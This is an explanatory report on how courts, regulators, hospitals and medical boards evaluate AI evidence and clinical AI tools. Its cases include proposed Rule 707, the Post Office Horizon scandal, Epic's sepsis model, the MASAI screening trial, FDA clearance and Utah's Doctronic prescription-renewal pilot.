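### The May 2026 redraft

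The committee decided on May 7, 2026 not to move the rule forward. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, as an information item for the June 3–4 meeting, so the Standing Committee had no recommendation to accept or reject.

Members did agree on which of three redrafts to study. One required an expert to establish reliability before trial, and another also required an expert at trial. Under the version they chose, the party offering AI output ordinarily has to provide an expert, but in "exceptional circumstances" the judge can rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice.

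The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Instead of simple instruments, it exempts facts that a court may accept without proof, as courts already do with distances from Google Maps. Shapiro called that test subjective. Roth expects courts to settle on a list of accepted technologies after a transition period.

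A draft note lists what judges should check: whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate.

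### An AI report that a doctor missed a diagnosis

Suppose a patient with lung cancer sues a radiologist who read an earlier chest scan as clear. The patient's lawyer runs that scan through an AI tool, which reports a visible growth and states that the radiologist missed it. The only witness is the paralegal who uploaded the file. A radiologist who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, so the redrafted Rule 707 would apply.

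| Requirement | What the patient's side would need | What the doctor's side would attack |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the jury | Results showing how often competent radiologists spot growths like this one | Software may detect things that a careful doctor could not have seen |
| Sufficient facts or data | The original scan file, the exact settings and instructions, and a description of the training data | A compressed or incomplete file, few patients like this one in the training data, or instructions that mentioned the later cancer |
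| Reliable methods | Tests on scans with known outcomes, giving rates of missed growths and false alarms, preferably by outside researchers | Tests run only by the vendor, on another version or for another purpose |
| Reliable application | Logs, repeated runs on the same scan, and proof that the scanner and patient fall within the tool's intended use | Results that change between runs, or other tools that the lawyer tried and did not mention |

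The first row is the hardest for the patient. Even a perfect tool would show only that software could detect the growth. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported, so the tests also have to measure how often radiologists make errors on similar scans. In most states the patient would need a medical expert on that question anyway, and that expert could also be questioned about the tool.

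The tool's error rates matter too. If it flags 90% of scans with a growth and wrongly flags 10% of clear ones, its likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If the other evidence put the probability of a growth at 50%, a flag raises it to 90%. If the other evidence put it at 10%, a flag raises it to 50%.

Trying several tools would weaken the evidence further. If the lawyer tried five tools, each with a 10% false alarm rate, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would flag a clear scan would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The doctor's lawyers should therefore ask for the results of every run on every tool, including runs that found nothing.

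Under the redraft, the judge would probably exclude the report if the paralegal were the only witness. With strong outside validation and a radiologist's sworn statement, the patient might get it admitted. Roth reads the requirement to "provide" an expert as allowing a written statement, which some experts already use in *Daubert* hearings. The draft note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. The committee had tentatively approved such a warning in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), because jurors cannot watch software face cross-examination as they can a human expert.

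### Deepfakes

Rule 707 covers output that a party openly attributes to AI. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images presented as genuine, raise a question of authenticity.

The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) to deal with deepfakes. A party who claims that an item is a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not genuine, which is a higher standard than usual. Under the current rules, a witness who recognises the people in a video can normally authenticate it, although a deepfake may fool that witness.

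Courts have begun to disagree about how to handle videos challenged as deepfakes. The committee's minutes describe a New York appeals court that excluded an alleged deepfake video as insufficiently authenticated, over a dissent that accused the majority of shifting the burden of proof. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony about a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought the draft would have changed both results.

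Such disputes are rare so far. When the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Shapiro also questioned how anyone could make the initial showing if good deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances can give a fake away, such as which device a file came from.

### The October meeting

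The committee planned to test both drafts at its October 15 meeting in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*), with one panel of AI experts and another of trial lawyers. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents business interests, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether either rule is necessary and whether companies could work with the rules as technology changes.

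*OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (International Business Times UK, October 16, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could challenge courts, though few cases had appeared. This supports Capra's argument that the technology companies have no dependable detector, and makes it less clear what the experts could tell a judge to look for.

The FRE 707 project now seems more likely to stall than to produce a rule soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, citing burdens on lawyers, slow rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

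Ontario has moved faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November.

American judges can use the draft note's list of checks without waiting for a rule. A federal or state judge could order any party who offers an AI conclusion to give notice, hand over the tool's version and logs, and name someone able to explain its error rate. These orders would not bind other judges, but the resulting rulings would show the committee how often such evidence appears and whether the draft's requirements are workable.

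### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts start from the opposite assumption. They presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal because the requirement was burdensome and did little to expose real faults. Parliament repealed the section, and courts returned to the older common-law presumption that the computer had been working properly.

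The legal presumption that computers work correctly mattered in the prosecutions of people who ran local post offices. Horizon, the Post Office accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing from their branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. To challenge the figures, a defendant had to point to evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for Horizon data before her trial, and in 2010 she went to prison while pregnant.

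In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could and did cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. The legal presumption that computers work correctly contributed to the convictions, but so did the Post Office's failure to investigate properly and disclose what it knew, as the Court of Appeal found. Some defendants had also pleaded guilty. The presumption made the Post Office's failures more damaging, because a prosecutor who disclosed nothing could still rely on the computer.

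From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on whether to change the presumption. Reformers face the same drafting problem as the Americans, because police rely every day on text messages, breath tests and phone records that few defendants dispute. English courts are also asking more of experts who use AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge told experts to be open about using AI, in line with a recommendation from the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body.

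In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed that courts presume a computer reliable only after the party relying on its records discloses the known-error logs, a history of changes to the software and any relevant audits. If those revealed a possible problem, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. Disclosure would take little work for ordinary records, and it would have given the Horizon defendants the documents they needed. An American court could attach the same condition to AI output, which would reduce the advantage of the party that controls the system.

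## Testing and certifying AI tools for use on patients

Courts usually examine an AI conclusion after a dispute has begun, when an opposing lawyer has a reason to look for flaws. Hospitals have to judge a tool before they use it, and the patients it affects may never know it exists. Hospitals and regulators therefore depend on earlier tests, some of which provide much stronger evidence than others.

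### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The company runs the tool on data it has chosen | Failures on other patients, and flaws in the company's definition of a correct answer |
| External validation | Researchers run the tool on data from places or people that the developer did not use | Problems that appear only with live data |
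| Silent trial | The tool runs on current patients, but staff do not see the output | Whether staff would act on the output, and whether patients would benefit |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients receive care that uses the tool | Rare harms, and differences at other hospitals |
| Monitoring in use | The hospital or the maker tracks results after adoption | What would have happened without the tool |

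The evidence gets stronger from the developer's own tests up to the randomised trial. Randomisation makes the patients treated with the tool and those treated without it alike on average, so a difference in their results probably comes from the tool. Monitoring has no such comparison group, so it is weaker at showing that a tool helps, but only monitoring can reveal that a tool has got worse since its trial.

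A tool can do well in a silent trial and still not help anyone, for instance if it flags patients whom doctors are already treating. A trial also needs enough sick patients, because by the 3/n rule, a tool that misses none of 100 cases could still miss about 3% of cases in the long run.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

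In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or higher, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. For every 1,000 hospital stays, this means:

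- 66 patients had sepsis, of whom the model caught 22 and missed 44
- 181 patients triggered an alert, of whom 159 did not have sepsis

Researchers often summarise such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

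Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and gives an AUC of 0.65. Results varied between hospitals far more than chance would explain. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes similar variation across nine hospitals.

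Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing records, which are unreliable for that purpose, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

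The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another evaluation in which the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

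Epic disputed the Michigan findings, saying that the researchers had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team and that each hospital should tune the threshold for its own staff (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Changing the threshold does not change the AUC, so it could not close the gap with Epic's own figures.

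Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis but had not received antibiotics in time, and they accounted for about 5 in every 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each one. A hospital might accept that workload if a nurse could check each patient quickly, but doctors who get that many false alarms may start ignoring the alerts.

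### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, switched to Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition based on organ damage alongside a suspected infection. It was also a different type of model, and each hospital could retrain it on its own past patients.

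*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new one had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the old one.

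The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's cutoff score could miss many more patients than it expected, or flag many more healthy ones.

The new model also gives no reliable prediction in the first hour unless a blood count is available. For that reason, the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from their accuracy figures. If they had counted those patients as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%.

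Staff at all four health systems could see the new model's alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders help to classify the patient as having a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the model, so the effect was probably small.

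A silent trial avoids this problem. From March to August 2024, the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, ran the new model on 198,494 visits and hid its scores from staff. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition, which supports the results from the four other health systems. By two other standard definitions, the AUC was 0.94 and 0.85. The result therefore depends heavily on the definition, as it did with Epic's first model.

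At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition. It flagged 21% of all visits, and only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. That share was no better than at Michigan in 2021, partly because sepsis was less common among the Massachusetts patients, most of whom went home from the emergency department.

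Neither study tested whether the new model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that either version improves patients' outcomes. That study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. The hospital may also have begun to notice milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts had no effect.

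As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new, better version of Epic's model. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, even though several outside studies had found it weak and it had lost researchers' trust.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray, in the Swedish screening programme. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this double reading with AI-supported reading by randomly assigning women to one or the other.

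*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI group, in which software called Transpara rated each scan's risk. One radiologist read the scans rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk. The software also gave the radiologists information to help them decide.

The researchers published a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women before the full results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers treated the result as evidence that detection had not fallen. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

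In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. With AI, they also had 44% fewer scans to read, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Reading each woman's scan twice takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so the AI group needed about 1,120.

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the woman. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next appointment. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of these should appear. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI did not make the rate meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity,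 the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel concluded that these results confirm a role for AI in the future of breast screening. Other researchers have found similar gains in non-randomised studies, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers the routine use of AI in Germany's programme.

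The MASAI trial does not show that AI can read scans alone, because radiologists read every scan in the trial. It tested one product in a country where two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic there could not save as much work by cutting second readings. The trial has not shown that using AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, and finding that out would take many more years.

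### What the FDA accepts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. It had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If no similar device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, which creates a new category that companies can cite for later products.

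The FDA cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, a company that sells software developed at Johns Hopkins University, on April 30, 2026. According to the public summary, reproduced by Innolitics (2026), the company sought clearance by comparing its tool with the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA had authorised through the De Novo route. ImmunoScore gives one score for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis, while Bayesian Health's tool continuously monitors every adult in the hospital. The company argued that these differences raised no new questions about safety, and the FDA found the tools equivalent.

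The company tested its tool on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. It had set a target in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should exceed 80% for both the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of other patients correctly not flagged. The tool met the target for patients without sepsis, at 89.5%. But it caught 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. With so few cases, it would have had to catch about 85% to meet the target. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on "the totality of device performance".

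| Per 1,000 hospital visits | Epic's first model, Michigan | Epic's new model, Massachusetts | Bayesian Health's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 29 | 30 |
| Caught | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| Missed | 44 | 5 | 6 |
| False alarms | 159 | 188 | 101 |

The three studies used different patients and definitions, so the table doesn't show which tool is best. Bayesian Health, for example, counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after sepsis began, so some of those flags may have come too late to be warnings.

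The tool may well be useful despite missing its target, but a target set in advance is supposed to stop a company from choosing a favourable standard after seeing the results. If the FDA clears devices that miss their targets, a hospital has to read the summary to find out whether a device met its target.

Some evidence suggests that Bayesian Health's sepsis tool saves lives. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports a 2022 study of more than 764,000 visits in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital if clinicians acted on the alerts. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review, rated the study at serious risk of bias. The study compared patients whose teams confirmed an alert within three hours with patients whose teams did not. Teams may respond faster to patients who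 are clearly ill, or on shifts with more staff, and both factors also affect survival.

A company can also ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, it describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they might create. It can then make those changes without a new application. Without a plan, it has to decide whether each change is big enough to need a new clearance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices at the end of 2024. These plans suit models that hospitals retrain on their own patients' data, as Epic's customers do. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that Bayesian Health's tool has no plan of this kind.

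New versions of an AI tool can perform worse, as newer versions of ChatGPT did on citations. A change plan should therefore state the test result each new version must achieve and require the company to keep the old version if the new one falls short.

### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, according to MedTech Dive. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation, meaning tests on real patients or their data, were more likely to be recalled. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* links the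 problem to the 510(k) route, which does not generally require companies to test devices on patients before selling them.

Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that among 903 devices, those with no information on supporting clinical studies were also more likely to be recalled. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

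Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, so a link between missing validation and recalls does not prove that validation prevents them. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a recall may involve only a software update, and a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. A spokesperson for the US health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

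Recalls can miss a problem, as they did with Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals had used it for three years before the Michigan study, and the problem came to light only because researchers chose to look for it.

### Generative AI and software outside the FDA's reach

The FDA has no specific standard yet for medical devices that use generative AI. On August 18, 2026 it issued a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards, according to FDA (2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November it still planned to develop a policy, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

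The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that gives patients general information would rank low on both, and one that can order treatment would rank high. The approach makes sense because checking the output of a chatbot that can write anything is much harder than counting how often a sepsis alert is right.

Many such devices will run on a model from another company, which may not want to share how it built the model. The FDA has suggested that these companies could voluntarily give it this information in confidential "master files", according to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026). The FDA would then know more about the model than the company selling the device, but it could still lack information about models whose developers don't submit files.

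Some medical software is not legally a device, so the FDA does not review it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain software that supports a clinician's decisions. Broadly, to qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software for billing and scheduling is also exempt.

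The exemption assumes that clinicians will check the recommendation, but they may not check it carefully enough. In a simulated inbox test by Biro and colleagues, most doctors overlooked errors in AI-drafted messages. It can also be hard to tell whether a product is exempt. Epic's sepsis model spread through hundreds of hospitals years before the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which Akin Gump's *FDA Authorizes First AI-Enabled Test to Predict Sepsis* describes as the first AI tool of its kind. Hospitals are often the only institutions that vet exempt software before it is used on patients.

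### Certification by the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits American hospitals, has begun to check how they handle AI. In June 2025 it partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI in health care. Joint Commission (2025) said that the work would reach more than 80% of American health care organisations and programmes. That figure counts those that might receive the guidance, whether or not they follow it.

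The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on September 17, 2025. It recommends that hospitals adopt AI policies, validate tools locally and monitor them, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025). CHAI has since released more detailed playbooks on subjects such as risk assessment and dealing with vendors.

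In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, a voluntary certification based on the guidance, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas inspectors look at: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Any health care organisation can apply, even one the Joint Commission does not accredit.

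In August, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, became the first to earn the certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The inspector chose an AI tool from the group's inventory and asked for everything about it, including the vendor contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it and its risk assessment. The inspector then asked staff how they used the tool, and whether they followed it without question or didn't know it existed.

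This method can catch problems that don't show up in a written policy. An inspector who chose a sepsis model could ask how accurate it is at that hospital and how many false alarms it produces. A hospital still using Epic's first model would have to explain why it hadn't replaced it.

But the certificate covers the organisation, not its tools. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the programme does not evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital could follow every procedure and still choose a weak tool. Product certification, such as FDA clearance, covers the tool but does not test how a particular hospital uses it.

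Device companies pay the FDA a fee for each application and fund their own studies, and health care organisations pay the Joint Commission for its inspections. An accreditor that depends on fees has some reason not to be too strict, especially if its scheme is voluntary and applicants can leave. Publishing the number of applicants who fail would help outsiders judge how strict the accreditor is.

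No organisation is publicly known to have lost the AI certification, but the scheme is only a few months old, so this is weak evidence about its standards. Until the Joint Commission refuses or withdraws a certificate, outsiders will not know what an organisation has to do wrong to lose one.

### Whether these demands delay useful tools

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, warned the FDA in October 2026 that rules poorly set "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The Chamber thus allows that rules can be too loose as well as too strict. It also wants the FDA not to regulate software that is not legally a device.

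Delay can lead to avoidable deaths. The FDA took almost 14 months to clear Bayesian Health's tool. If the tool really cuts deaths from sepsis by 18%, a hospital with 100 such deaths a year would have about 18 preventable deaths for each year it waited. Women in the control group of the MASAI trial also missed whatever benefit the AI provided.

But that calculation depends on the tool working, which weak evidence cannot establish. Hospitals quickly adopted Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan. A bad tool also takes up staff time that could go to other patients and makes doctors less willing to trust a better one later.

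Strong tests don't have to take long, either. The silent trial in Massachusetts lasted less than six months and exposed no patient to an unproven alert. In MASAI, about half the women benefited from AI while the researchers were still testing it, and the AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

Tinglong Dai, a Johns Hopkins professor who worked on the recall study, says regulators could either require human studies before sale or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (quoted in Optometry Times, 2025). Expiring approvals answer the Chamber's objection better, since patients get the tool early and the company has a strong reason to finish its study. They are riskier for tools that act without a clinician, which could harm people before the approval expires.

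The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on what the tool does. A silent trial is a reasonable minimum for an alert that a nurse or doctor will check. A tool that replaces part of a clinician's work, as the AI did in MASAI, should have to pass a randomised trial against the people who do that work now.

Small hospitals would struggle to run even a silent trial on their own because they see too few cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If one of them had tested a tool on 51 cases and it had caught 80%, its true detection rate could have been from about 69% to 91%. Small hospitals could pool their results, or a regulator could require the vendor to pay for validation at several of them before selling to the rest.

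## Medical boards and the staged approval of AI prescribing

State medical boards license and discipline people, while the FDA clears devices and the Joint Commission certifies hospitals. When AI contributes to a medical error, a board usually holds the doctor who relied on it responsible. That approach is hard to apply to software that renews prescriptions itself, which Utah began testing in January 2026.

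### Holding the doctor responsible

The New Mexico Medical Board (2024) issued its AI policy in November 2024 and revised it in August 2025. Doctors and physician assistants may use AI to support their judgement but not to replace it, and they remain "legally and professionally responsible" for any care decision that AI influences. They must also tell patients when they use it. Failing to understand or oversee an AI tool properly can count as unprofessional conduct, with penalties ranging from a letter of concern to fines, compulsory retraining and loss of licence. The policy describes no actual case, so doctors have little idea which failures would lead to which penalty.

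New Mexico requires less of the tools. A tool can qualify if it has FDA authorisation, if it supports a practitioner's decisions without making them, or if its maker discloses its intended use, limitations, training data and known biases. Read literally, the disclosure option allows a tool nobody has tested, and the board relies on the doctor to choose well.

New Mexico's sources include the 2024 AI guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association. In its application, Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, cited the guidance's call for doctors, regulators and innovators to work together. In May 2026 the Federation announced a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision", and will also study state programmes that relax the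 rules for trials.

### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Doctronic runs a free AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the Legislature created in 2024, can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company if the agency regulating the field agrees. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, and Utah's medical board only advises it.

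The two agencies and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division will not act against the company for unlawful conduct, including practising without a licence, when its AI renews a prescription. The waiver lasts 12 months and applies only to these renewals.

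Every renewal names a doctor as the prescriber, but the Division also agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who has no other part in the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the licensing standards for responsible professionals "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the signed contract. The agreement probably doesn't protect a doctor who reviews a request and gets it wrong, and patients can still sue.

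To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that AI produced the renewal and can refer it back.

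The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs also leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. It originally included the blood thinner apixaban, the steroid prednisone and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

### Three phases of review

Utah's plan is an example of staged permission, which starts with full human review and loosens only as results meet set conditions.

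1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including the concordance rate (the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the AI's recommendation). It sets no pass mark, so the state could see the results before deciding whether they were good enough.

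A rare fault could take a long time to find in the third phase. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 500. Doctors who check 10% of them have about a 19% chance of checking either of that month's two errors, and they would still have to recognise it. At 5%, the chance is under 10%. Reviewers could improve their odds with the same effort by checking blood thinners more often than allergy tablets.

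Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was also a concordance study. Its AI and the doctor chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of 500 urgent-care video visits and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

Outside testers have also tried to break the system, an exercise called red teaming. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that they found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately manipulated the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevented the release of controlled substances. This addresses the risk from drug-seekers better than the risk to ordinary patients. A patient who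 is desperate not to run out of a medicine may also give false answers without meaning to attack the system.

By then the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to grade the cases in which its doctors disagreed with the system, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* made the pilot public on January 6, 2026, more than ten weeks after the signing. Members of the medical board say they heard about it only after the system was live.

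At the board's March meeting, several members said the company was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. The chair, Alan Smith, a doctor and pharmacist, said, "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths." Zach Boyd, director of the AI office, told the members that individual doctors could not opt out, because the service deals directly with patients.

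Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board called on April 20 for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued in a letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without one, they wrote, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

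The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the Division's director, Mark Steinagel, wrote that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the usual standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They reminded board members that their role is advisory, and complained that the board had bypassed the open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting.

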